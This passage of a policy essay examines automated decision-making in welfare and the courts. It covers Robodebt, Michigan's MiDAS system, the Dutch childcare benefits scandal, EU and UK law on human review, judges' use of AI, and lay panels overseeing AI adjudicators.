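People who reached the tribunal often won. On 8 March 2017 Carney, a law professor who also sat on the tribunal, ruled that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight, so it could not establish a debt. He ordered the department to recalculate using fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. A lawyer in the department advised that the ruling contained no error worth appealing. Carney took part in these events and is also one of their main historians, but the royal commission reached the same view of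 the law.

Carney estimates that about 400 of the debts reached the tribunal and that about 210 of its rulings went against the scheme. These rulings helped almost nobody except the people who had appealed. The tribunal heard such cases in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal by the department would have led to a second hearing, held in public. The department began one appeal, against a ruling of May 2018, but dropped it. Internal advice had warned that the case would bring the question of legality into the open and undermine the "whole approach", according to a summary of the commission's report by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

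Tribunal members generally did not know about one another's rulings, and the department did not tell them. It then justified ignoring the rulings partly by saying that members disagreed. But not sharing the rulings had made disagreement more likely, because a member who did not know of the March 2017 decision had to work out the law alone.

The manager of the department's appeals branch had not read that decision. She told the commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 per person. The volume doesn't explain why she missed this one, because her branch had included the March 2017 decision in a list of rulings on the scheme, and she had passed that list to the department's chief lawyer.

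Lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy had also warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way was unlawful, and officials later hid their advice from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The scheme was meant to save money, and the commission found that senior officials did not want to hear that it was illegal.

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court to challenge a debt raised under Australia's Robodebt scheme. The department recalculated the debt within days, and the commission concluded that the government was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging. Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. In November the government conceded, the court declared Amato's debt unlawful, and the department stopped raising debts from averages alone. The two cases stopped a practice that hundreds of tribunal appeals had not,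 because a court judgment is public and other people can rely on it.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Many people harmed by Michigan's automated system never had a real chance to appeal. The state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Its tasks included checking for fraud by comparing claimants' statements with employers' records. In some cases it made the same mistake as Robodebt, spreading a person's wages evenly over three months and then accusing them of working while claiming benefits.

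When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account. Many of these claimants had found jobs and stopped using their accounts. If they didn't reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud. The agency demanded the money back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the original sum. It could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. Claimants had 30 days to contest the finding, but some learned of it only when the agency took the money.

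The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period:

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency made about 44,000 false findings of fraud. The error rate was much lower when a person was involved, though those cases may have differed from the rest. Even with a person involved, nearly half of the agency's fraud findings were wrong.

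Some people who appealed in time won before administrative law judges, who hear disputes with state agencies. But each win settled only one case, and the agency did not reopen others in response. Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year. It agreed to review its earlier findings only when it settled the lawsuit in 2017, and it then refunded about $21 million.

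A separate lawsuit sought damages. The state argued that the claimants had sued too late because the time limit started with the notices, which many of them had never seen. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit started when the agency took their money. The court confirmed in 2022 that they could claim damages from the state, which then settled for $20 million, nine years after MiDAS began.

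Starting an appeal deadline when software sends a message shields an agency from appeals by people it failed to reach. Many of these claimants could have appealed if the deadline had run from the day they learned of the decision or first lost money because of it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents appealed against demands to repay their childcare allowance, and for years the courts ruled against them. The tax administration paid the allowance first and checked later whether parents had been entitled to it. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and if they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, officials demanded the whole year's allowance back. A mother who had received €10,000 could have to repay all of it because she was €300 short on her own contribution.

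Software had a smaller role in the Dutch case than in Australia or Michigan. From 2013, a risk model that learned from earlier cases helped choose which applications staff should examine, and not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's risk score. Officials then made the decisions, and they labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which usually barred them from repaying in affordable instalments. Families lost homes, jobs and relationships. The government has since recognised more than 35,000 parents as victims.

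The highest court for these disputes, a division of the Council of State, held that the law left no room to reduce the demand. Some district judges tried to be more lenient, but most followed the higher court, as judges in such a system normally should. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed itself and ruled that officials could consider how harsh the result would be. Parliament had not changed the statute, so the court could have read it that way earlier.

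A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the administrative courts had neglected their duty to protect individuals, and the government resigned the following month. In October 2021 a working group of district judges acknowledged that they had followed the strict interpretation for too long and should have done more to challenge it. In its own review, published that November, the Council of State accepted that it should have changed course sooner, and the head of its judicial division apologised.

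Human appeal judges do not always soften the decisions of rigid software. Many of these judges applied the letter of the rule even with the parents in front of them, and because the judges followed a single precedent, their mistakes were as uniform as a computer's.

Parents who appealed against the repayment demand also had little chance to question why the risk model had selected them. Carney would not allow individual appeals against software that only selects people for investigation, since human investigators also have to choose whom to check first. He would instead have regulators check such tools for bias. This is sensible as long as regulators actually do so, because a parent who sees only her own file can't tell that the model selects foreigners more often.

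Carney also cites research by Maarten Bouwmeester, a Dutch legal scholar, on why controls on automated welfare fail in several countries. The reasons include secrecy about how the systems work, complicated procedures, a shortage of legal aid and strong political pressure to be tough on claimants.

### What carries over to newer AI

None of these schemes used a modern language model. Robodebt and MiDAS relied largely on fixed rules, and the Dutch courts' worst error was in how they read a statute. A better model would not necessarily have prevented these errors. If the Australian government had told a language model to treat average income as proof of a debt, a model that followed instructions as closely as those Katz and Zamir tested would probably have done so.

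Whatever kind of software an agency uses, one decision about how to calculate income can harm half a million people before the first appeal is heard. If the agency adopted the software to save money, it also has a reason to treat each appeal it loses as a special case.

Language models may make faults harder to trace. Everyone whose income Robodebt averaged was affected by the same fault, which an expert could describe in a sentence. A language model might misread only medical reports that use a certain phrase, or make mistakes when a claimant writes in poor English. Two people harmed by the same fault might get refusals that look different, each with a plausible explanation that discourages an appeal.

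But a language model, unlike Robodebt, could detect that the student's income varied, ask her in plain language for her payslips and read them. If agencies used models in this way, fewer people would need to appeal.

### Correcting everyone with the same problem

An appeal body that finds a general fault needs the power to make the agency look for other victims. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials identify important tribunal rulings and report them to senior staff, and that the tribunal publish them. Australia replaced its tribunal in 2024. The new one can publish anonymised decisions, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies. The reports can also go to a separate council that oversees administrative law, and agencies then have three months to tell the council what they have done.

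The early results are mixed. In 2024 a panel of the old tribunal found that officials had apparently assigned a person's income to the wrong fortnights. The department suspended recovery of similar debts fairly promptly, and the new tribunal's president reported the problem to the council, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. From April 2022, automated penalties for job seekers did not match the law, but Carney notes that the tribunal neither detected this nor referred it to anyone.

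Finding the other victims can be difficult if the agency has kept poor records. Australian officials had not tagged Robodebt cases, so to count the tribunal appeals, staff had to search debt files by hand for people whose earnings seemed suspiciously steady from one fortnight to the next. With good records, the agency in Marit's case could search for every refusal in which the last month's pay was missing and have the software decide them all again that evening.

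Reopening cases costs money, and governments may refuse to pay. British claimants showed that Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, treated those with irregular paydays unfairly. The government argued that rebuilding the system would be too expensive, and Carney reports that it did not change the design. A law could counter this by automatically suspending a rule or debt in all similar cases once a tribunal finds it unlawful, unless the agency appeals within a few weeks. Such a law would have forced the Australian government to defend averaging in public or stop using it.

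### Logs instead of explanations

If a reviewer asks an AI adjudicator built on a language model why it refused a claim, the model writes a new explanation after the fact. That explanation may give a good legal reason for the refusal that had nothing to do with how the model reached it.

A log made at the time of the decision is better evidence. For Marit's refusal, it should include the exact version of the model and its instructions, the documents the model received, the register entry and the date the software read it, any intermediate calculations, and any changes a person made. Even a complete log won't fully explain the decision, since a model's output doesn't always include everything that influenced it, but it lets a reviewer rerun the case. If adding the missing payslip turns the refusal into an approval, the cause is clear. The agency has a much more serious problem if changing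 only Marit's name produces an approval, because that means her name affected the decision.

The appeal body can do such a rerun only if it has access to the same model. It would not have access if the agency had deleted that version or the supplier refused to share it.

The parties need some of this information too. In *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the law professors Veronika Fikfak and Laurence Helfer propose that courts tell the parties what kind of tool was used and whether the judges accepted, changed or rejected its recommendation. Fikfak and Helfer oppose full automation in human rights courts partly because parties normally can't appeal those courts' decisions, so a mistake is likely to be final.

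### Would AI judges freeze the law?

Appeals also change the law. When a higher court decides a new question, its ruling becomes a precedent that lower courts follow, and later rulings refine it. Rebecca Crootof fears that AI would slow this process. Her 2019 paper, *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, argues that a legal rule becomes harder to change once officials turn it into software. The software learns from old decisions, updating it costs money, and people who benefit from the existing version will defend it. The rule is also less visible than a statute, so fewer people think of challenging it.

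Suppose a benefit rule treats people who live together as a couple differently from people who live alone, and in older rulings, judges took a shared address as strong evidence of a relationship. Then rents rise, and many separated couples keep sharing a flat because neither person can afford to leave. Human judges would hear about this from the people who appear before them, and perhaps from their own friends, and might give a shared address less weight over several years. Software trained on the older rulings could keep refusing these couples' claims.

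A human reviewer may not catch an automated system's errors. Crootof notes that reviewers are supposed to step in when a case is unusual. As more separated couples share flats, for example, their cases stop being unusual, and a reviewer who sees the system refuse them every day may think refusal is the normal result. Automation bias makes reviewers even less likely to override the system, and judges who rarely decide a case from the beginning may lose the skill.

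Some stability is welcome, because a society might want to fix certain rights in software so that a later government can't quietly erode them. Crootof compares this to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. But whoever writes the code then binds people who had no say in it.

The technical part of this argument has weakened since 2019. Crootof was writing about systems that found patterns in old data and could not easily adapt. A current language model can read and apply a ruling the day it is issued, whereas an agency with 5,000 case workers might need months to retrain them. Crootof also mentions Volokh's suggestion that the state replace its AI judges every three years to keep up with changing attitudes.

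Someone still has to decide whether the law should change, and they need to see the cases where the old rule no longer works. If software settles nearly every claim and few people appeal, judges will rarely see those cases. The remedy is to keep sending some real disputes to human judges. Australia's new tribunal has a panel of senior members for cases that raise "an issue of significance to administrative decision-making", and other members must take its rulings into account. A similar panel could hear cases that the software flags as unlike any of its precedents, along with a random sample of the rest in case it misses some.

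### A second AI as the appeal body

An agency could have another AI system hear appeals. The strongest reason to do so is that British claimants now wait eight months for a person to hear their appeal, while a second system could answer within a day. It could also check every refusal before the agency sends it.

The agency in the earlier example wrongly refuses 30,000 people and rightly refuses 200,000. A mediocre second system might flag only a fifth of the wrong refusals (6,000) and mistakenly flag 5% of the correct ones (10,000). If people then examined those 16,000 files and corrected the errors, they would help five times as many claimants as the 1,200 who won their appeals. One person checking 30 files a day would need about 530 working days, so the job would take two or three people roughly a year.

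The second system might share the first one's systematic errors and catch only its random ones. Marit would then see her refusal confirmed and might reasonably conclude that there was no point in appealing further. The second system should therefore come from a different supplier, accept new evidence and ask claimants what is missing from the file.

The tribunal should also choose and run its own system for appeals, just as it has its own members. If the same ministry writes the instructions for both systems, an order to treat average income as proof would apply unchanged to both the first decision and the appeal.

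An AI appeal body could be allowed to approve claims but not to make a refusal final. If it found Marit's missing payslip, she would be paid the next day. If it upheld the refusal, she could still ask for a fresh hearing before a person. The tribunal's human members would have more time for her case because the software had already settled the easy appeals. The agency would still need to audit the approvals.

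## What human involvement does the law now require?

As of late 2026, European data protection law often lets an agency's software decide claims alone, as long as the claimant can ask for a person to review the decision. Courts are stricter, with the judiciaries of England, Quebec, India and China all insisting that judges decide cases themselves. But much of this is guidance or still in draft, and a litigant who suspects a judge left the work to a chatbot has almost no way to prove it.

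### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects, such as refusing them unemployment benefit, or affects them in a similarly serious way. The regulation allows such decisions if the person explicitly consents, if they are necessary for a contract with the person, or if EU or national law authorises them and includes suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can always demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In the third, legislators have more freedom to choose the safeguards.

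Agencies usually need such a statute. Norway applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU, and Nav's claimants have a right to a case worker's assessment. German administrative law lets an agency fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion. With such a provision, a German agency could automate adding up Marit's pay, but it could not automate a decision to forgive a debt if the law leaves that to an official's discretion.

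An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid the rule by having one firm calculate the score and another sign the decision.

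The same reasoning could apply to a case worker who approves 300 of the software's refusals a day. But the claimant would have to show that the case worker relied heavily on the software, and the Dane County trial showed that a person can often agree with software without relying on it.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit rating. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her data the system had used and how, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Under this ruling, someone like Marit could find out that the software had counted 141,000 kroner and see which month was missing.

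### The British approach

The UK kept the EU's rule after Brexit but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally let software alone make important decisions if they tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a human intervene on request. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

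The rules remain tighter for sensitive data such as health records. An organisation can fully automate a decision based on such data only with the person's explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. The government could therefore automate an earnings test much more easily than decisions about a disability benefit like PIP, which depend on medical evidence.

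A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. The ICO published draft guidance on what this means in March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. As Inside Privacy explains, the draft requires active rather than token involvement by someone trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. The people who design a system don't count, because they finish their work before there is a case to decide. By the same logic, having a panel of citizens approve the software's settings in advance would not make its decisions any less automated.

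The draft also excludes systems that only apply rules a human has already set, such as a till that rejects certain types of payment card. This makes sense for a till, but an agency could argue that its earnings test, or even Robodebt's averaging of annual income, does the same. The agency might lose, because the draft takes a broad view of decisions that affect people's rights. If it won, hundreds of thousands of people could lose the safeguards because the software was too simple, even though Robodebt, one of the worst failures on record, used very simple software.

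Organisations also misjudge how much their staff contribute to decisions. The ICO looked at recruitment with the help of more than 30 employers, many of whom said their tools only supported human decisions. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement, so the tools were making the decisions and the applicants should have had the legal safeguards.

### What must the overseer of a court's AI be able to do?

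The EU's AI Act regulates AI software and the organisations that make and use it. It classes an AI system as high-risk if a court uses it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. AI for similar work in arbitration is also high-risk, as is AI that public authorities use to assess benefit or asylum claims. Software that only transcribes hearings or removes names from judgments is not high-risk. A system can also be exempt if it only improves work that a person has already finished. Frankfurt's Frauke, which assembles the text after the judge has ruled, might qualify for this exemption, but a system like Taiwan's, which proposes the whole ruling, would not.

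Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- stay alert to automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Under Article 26, the court or agency must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These requirements are sensible, but reviewers also need a minimum time for each case, access to evidence outside the file, and a rule that they form a view before seeing the software's answer. Neither article includes these.

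Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each output. It does require this for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. No similar rule covers benefit refusals or draft judgments.

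The EU AI Act's clearest statement about judges is in its preamble, which says that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A preamble helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties by itself. If an EU country passed a law letting software decide small claims, with safeguards, opponents would therefore have a stronger case under the right to a fair trial than under Article 14 of the Act.

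These duties also won't apply until 2 December 2027, because a July amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its developer later changes it substantially, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. A court that buys an existing drafting tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied.

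The Act may not apply to some of the software that has done the most harm. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, probably including Robodebt.

### May a judge delegate the decision?

A judge or arbitrator who lets an AI system decide a case may be breaking the much older rule that a person chosen by the law or the parties to decide a case must decide it personally. In 2026, two courts considered how this rule applies to AI.

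In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge ordered that the children stay and made the order enforceable while the father tried to appeal. The father challenged that enforcement, and shortly before the hearing his lawyers listed errors in the acting judge's ruling. Some citations led to unrelated cases, some quotations combined passages from different judgments, and one case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, did not exist.

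All three appeal judges left the children where they were. Two thought the enforcement order was correct and saw no need to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible source of the *Lubbe* case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it, since he had not yet had a chance to explain. If she could have concluded that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of the constitutional right to have a court decide one's dispute. Because she did not reach that conclusion, her remark does not bind later courts. She then decided the enforcement question again using genuine cases, and planned to send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which can discipline lawyers.

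The Superior Court of Québec went further in April, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care provider claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body. The arbitrator rejected the claim because the provider had missed a 90-day deadline for giving notice of the dispute. The article and all the rulings he cited to support his own reasoning were fictitious. Justice Martin Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority and failed to check the result. He annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this appears to be the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI.

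The award may still have been right about the deadline. Sheehan noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement, and he could not have annulled the award for a mistake of law anyway. He objected to how the arbitrator had reached it. The parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to his own reasoning. Judges often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to write reasons for it, so an arbitrator who delegates the writing may miss such a mistake.

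The weak point in the ruling is its inference from the fake citations that the arbitrator had delegated his decision to AI. He might have read the contract, decided that the provider was late, and only then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. That would have been careless, but the decision would still have been his. Sheehan drew the inference on the balance of probabilities, and it was stronger because every source was false. He also said that courts need not annul every award that contains a wrong reference or involves AI. Annulment depends on how serious the breach was and how much it affected the result.

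In a July 2026 ruling that Opperman quotes, India's Supreme Court held that a decision must be set aside if "even an iota" of fake AI material enters it, whether or not the material made any difference. Suppose a judge correctly dismisses an appeal but cites one invented case in a side remark. In India the parties would have to start again, while Sheehan's approach could let the decision stand. The Indian rule gives judges a strong reason to check for fake material, but a winning party who did nothing wrong has to pay for a second hearing.

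### How much help is too much?

Judges and arbitrators have always had human help. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026), a South African lawyer recalls writing the first draft of an arbitrator's award as a trainee in 1999. When the losing company found out, it challenged the award in court. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed to the trainee's role and the arbitrator had directed and revised the draft. The court held that the question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

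The same test could apply to AI. An arbitrator who settles each issue and then has software draft the award would probably pass, and one who signs a finished draft would not. Consent also matters, as Milo points out. Parties who choose the AAA's AI Arbitrator know that software will write the first draft, while the parties in Quebec had not agreed to anything similar.

A requirement that a human must decide can also hurt the person it is supposed to protect. In a 2018 Australian case, the tax office had sent a man named Pintarich a computer-generated letter that seemed to say a lump sum would clear his debt, including interest. He paid, and the office later demanded more interest. The Federal Court ruled against him by two to one because no official had made up their mind to waive the interest, so there was no decision for him to rely on. On that reasoning, an agency could refuse to honour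 mistakes its software made in someone's favour, though the dissenting judge thought the law should adapt to automated decisions.

### Guidance for judges

The written rules for judges agree that AI must not replace them but disagree about how much it may do.

| Rules | Status | What only the judge may do | What AI may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, October 2026 | Policy statement | Decide the case | Support decisions, after testing |
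| Quebec, August 2026 | Recommendations | Reason, assess credibility, choose the outcome, write the analysis | Prepare timelines and purely descriptive summaries |
| India, June 2026 | Draft regulations | Determine facts and law, pass sentence | Assist, with its output treated as advice |
| China, December 2022 | Supreme People's Court opinion | Make the judgment and bear responsibility for it | Find similar cases, help draft documents |

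England's approach is the most open of these to wider use of AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* calls its approach "cautious but positive" and expects AI to "support but not replace judicial decision-making". A judgment drafted by AI could count as either, depending on how carefully the judge reads it.

The Quebec courts' stricter guidelines, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, advise against using AI for any part of the analytical reasons. AI may help record what a witness said, but not select what is relevant or believable. An optional checklist for judges covers whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. This is a practical defence against anchoring that neither Article 14 nor England's statement spells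 out.

Quebec's distinction is less clear than it looks, because any summary leaves something out. If a witness talks for three hours and the AI's two-page summary omits a hesitant answer about the time of the crime, the AI has in effect decided that the answer didn't matter. To address this, the guidelines tell judges to check every summary against the recording, transcript or original document, but checking may use up the time that the summary saved.

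The courts' announcement of 4 September, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), presents the guidelines as recommendations. The courts may loosen the guidelines later. One reason the guidelines give for caution is the lack of a secure, approved tool, and the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that 22 judges tested AI agents in a pilot between December 2025 and March 2026.

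India's draft regulations on AI in courts would bar any court from reaching an outcome "through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone", according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026). They would apply to courts, tribunals and commissions that decide cases, once the chief justices bring them into force. The regulations were apparently still a draft in late November, when the Hindi newspaper Jagran described them as one.

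The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) requires officers to take reasonable care to verify AI output, but lets them skip verification if they record their reasons in writing. This exception conflicts with the court's own ruling a month later, in July. If a judge used the exception and missed an invented case, the judge would have followed the draft, but the decision would be "no decision in the eyes of the law" under the July ruling.

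China's opinion is the oldest of the four and gives AI the largest role. AI may not decide in a judge's place however advanced it becomes, and judges may treat its results only as a reference. But the opinion encourages courts to use AI throughout a case, including for drafting documents. It also supports software that warns when a judgment departs from the usual pattern. Such warnings may catch mistakes or corruption, but they could also make judges reluctant to depart from the pattern even when they have good reason and are formally free to do so.

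The Chinese and Quebec rules differ most on whether writing the reasons is part of deciding. Judges in Shenzhen who chose the outcome and then had a language model write the justification satisfied the Chinese opinion, because they made the decision themselves. Quebec's guidelines would advise against this because the judge should write the reasons too. Quebec's view is more persuasive for difficult cases, where writing can expose a weak argument. It matters less for routine uncontested debt claims, where the judge would otherwise copy standard paragraphs.

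Few legislatures have made such principles binding law. Italy did so in September 2025. Under its statute, when a court uses AI, the judge must still make every decision about how to interpret the law, how to assess the facts and evidence, and how to rule.

### Can anyone find out?

A rule against delegation has little effect if nobody can tell when a judge has broken it. *The right to a human judge*, an analysis of *FJL v TGO* by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, explains why a breach is hard to prove. Judges' deliberations are confidential, courts presume that judges keep their oath, and judges don't have to disclose how they drafted a ruling. The errors in *FJL v TGO* were found only because the father's lawyers checked the citations.

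Courts that check for invented cases to detect delegation will also mostly catch people who use weak tools carelessly. A judge who signs an accurate AI draft without reading it leaves no such trace, and better models will produce accurate drafts more often.

Disclosure would help, but the law firm Webber Wentzel knows of no binding rule anywhere that makes judges disclose AI assistance with a ruling. According to the firm, judges in England generally don't have to describe their preparatory work, and New Zealand tells its judges that they need not disclose chatbot use. Under the Council of Europe's guidelines of December 2025, by contrast, parties have a right to know which parts of a ruling AI assisted with. South Africa may adopt a binding rule, since media reports say that a draft policy would require judicial officers to name the tool and describe any material contribution it made.

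Disclosure also has drawbacks. Losing parties might challenge every ruling in which a judge admitted using AI to shorten a paragraph, which would put honest judges at a disadvantage to secretive ones. A duty to disclose only material contributions, like the one reported in South Africa, would reduce this problem, as would a confidential log that only an appeal court could open.

### Does a fair trial require a human judge?

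Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing within a reasonable time by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The article was drafted by 1950, when all judges were human, and it doesn't say that they must be. In a 2020 case about judicial appointments in Iceland, the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit, with technical competence and moral integrity. An AI could show competence in a test, but it is hard to see what its moral integrity would consist of. But the judgment was about how ministers choose people, and the court has not ruled on an AI judge.

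Even if Article 6 guarantees a human judge, that judge need not make the first decision. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), which arose from a minor traffic accident, the court accepted that officials could punish minor offences to reduce the courts' caseload, as long as the person could take the matter to a proper tribunal. The court has taken a similar approach to many administrative decisions, including some on benefits. A state could therefore plausibly let software refuse Marit's claim if a human tribunal could then examine both the facts and the law. The appeal would not be enough if the tribunal had to accept the software's figure for her earnings.

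This argument is much weaker for serious crimes, where a court must give the defendant a fair trial before convicting. The requirement of a hearing within a reasonable time also gives governments an argument for automation. But a state can't normally excuse long delays by citing a lack of judges, because the Convention requires it to organise its courts so that they can hear cases in time.

### American due process

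The US Constitution forbids the government to take life, liberty or property without "due process of law". In most disputes with agencies, courts decide what process is due using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical file, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three factors: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce mistakes and how far another safeguard would reduce them, and how much that safeguard would burden the government. Eldridge lost, partly because the medical evidence was mostly in writing and he could have a hearing after his benefits stopped.

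Under this test, a human reviewer is worth having mainly if they prevent mistakes. The agency in the earlier example refuses 230,000 claims a year, 30,000 of them wrongly. Suppose it could pay a case worker $20 to reread each file, or $60 to reread the file and call the claimant.

| Check before each refusal | Total cost | Wrong refusals caught | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the file | $4.6 million | 2% (600) | About $7,700 |
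| Reread the file and telephone | $13.8 million | 40% (12,000) | $1,150 |

If a wrong refusal costs a claimant $5,000 on average, the telephone call is worth its price and the cheaper check is not. The catch rates are invented and judges don't calculate this precisely, but the example shows why a court that takes *Mathews* seriously should ask what a human reviewer would do, not just whether there is one. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the test neglects dignity, and it still offers little support to someone who values being heard by a person for its own sake.

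*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned due process in sentencing. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his high risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its method secret. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score without knowing how the program had calculated it.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis could check the information that went into the score and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Judges must also receive a written warning about the tool's weaknesses, including concerns that it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

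These limits work only if a judge can see a score, set it aside and then report honestly what influenced the sentence. The war crimes experiment gives reason to doubt that judges can do this, so a list of independent reasons is weak evidence that the score didn't affect the sentence. Wisconsin's ruling doesn't bind other states, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### Does any rule require a lay person?

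None of these rules on automated or AI-assisted decisions requires a lay person to take part. Some are guidelines for judges, and the ICO's draft calls for a trained and qualified reviewer. India's proposed national body for AI in courts would include six judges, a ministry official and experts, according to DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026*. The EU's AI Act leaves slightly more room for lay people because it requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, but not a legal or technical profession. An agency could therefore appoint citizens as overseers if it trained them and gave them the power to override the software.

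Older laws do require lay people to take part in some cases, even if an accurate AI drafts the decision. An American state can't convict someone of a serious crime without offering a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court extended this protection by ruling that a federal agency could not fine people for securities fraud through its own judges, because the accused had a right to a jury. Agencies therefore can't give such cases to an AI adjudicator either. But the court left room for agencies to decide other matters without a jury, traditionally including immigration and public benefits.

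German law gives benefit claimants more human involvement. If Marit lived in Germany and the agency's software refused her unemployment benefit, she could object and then sue in a social court. A professional judge and two lay judges, one drawn from insured workers and the other from employers, normally decide such cases with one vote each. But the professional judge may decide alone in writing if the facts are clear and the law is not especially difficult.

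## Could juries or lay panels oversee an AI adjudicator?

Citizens could catch some of an AI adjudicator's mistakes, but a standard criminal jury would miss many. Online shopping platforms have used lay panels to settle millions of small disputes. No court appears to have used one to review an AI's decisions, so lay oversight of automated benefit, tax or criminal cases is still a proposal.

### Which features of a jury still help?

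Choosing jurors by lot is as useful a check on an AI adjudicator as on officials, because a ministry that wrote the AI's instructions could not also pick twelve people who would approve of the results. The ministry could still influence what the jurors see, especially if the same AI summarises the case file.

Short service is less useful because a juror who hears one case can't know that the software made the same mistake in 1,000 others, though it does keep jurors from growing numb. The missing month of pay looks like bad luck to a panel that sees only Marit's refusal, but after 30 such refusals the panel would start to suspect the income register. People who check a machine should therefore probably hear cases for a week or two, or at least get a list of similar complaints. The jurors who convicted Seema Misra in the Horizon scandal had no similar cases to compare with hers and no such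 list.

A group helps only if its members notice different things. If each of twelve citizens has a 20% chance of noticing the missing month, independently of the others, there is a 93% chance that at least one will, and that person can show the rest. If all twelve instead rely on the same chatbot's answer, and it detects the gap 60% of the time, each citizen is three times as likely to spot the problem, but the panel's chance falls to 60%.

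English jurors already commit a crime if they research their case online. A ban on chatbots would be hard to enforce if jurors worked from home, but easier if they sat together for a day and handed in their phones. After each juror had written down a first opinion, the court could offer them an AI assistant from a different supplier than the adjudicator's.

Jurors who don't have to give reasons are freer to show mercy, as in a criminal trial, but an agency can't fix its software if nobody tells it what went wrong. How much the lack of reasons matters depends on the panel's job.

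| Design | Who sits | What they see | What they can do | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury instead of the AI | Twelve citizens drawn by lot | Both sides' evidence at first hand | Decide the whole case | On shopping platforms, in small disputes |
| Lay appeal panel | Three citizens and a legal adviser | The AI's decision and log, and new evidence | Reverse the decision and order payment | On shopping platforms, against penalties |
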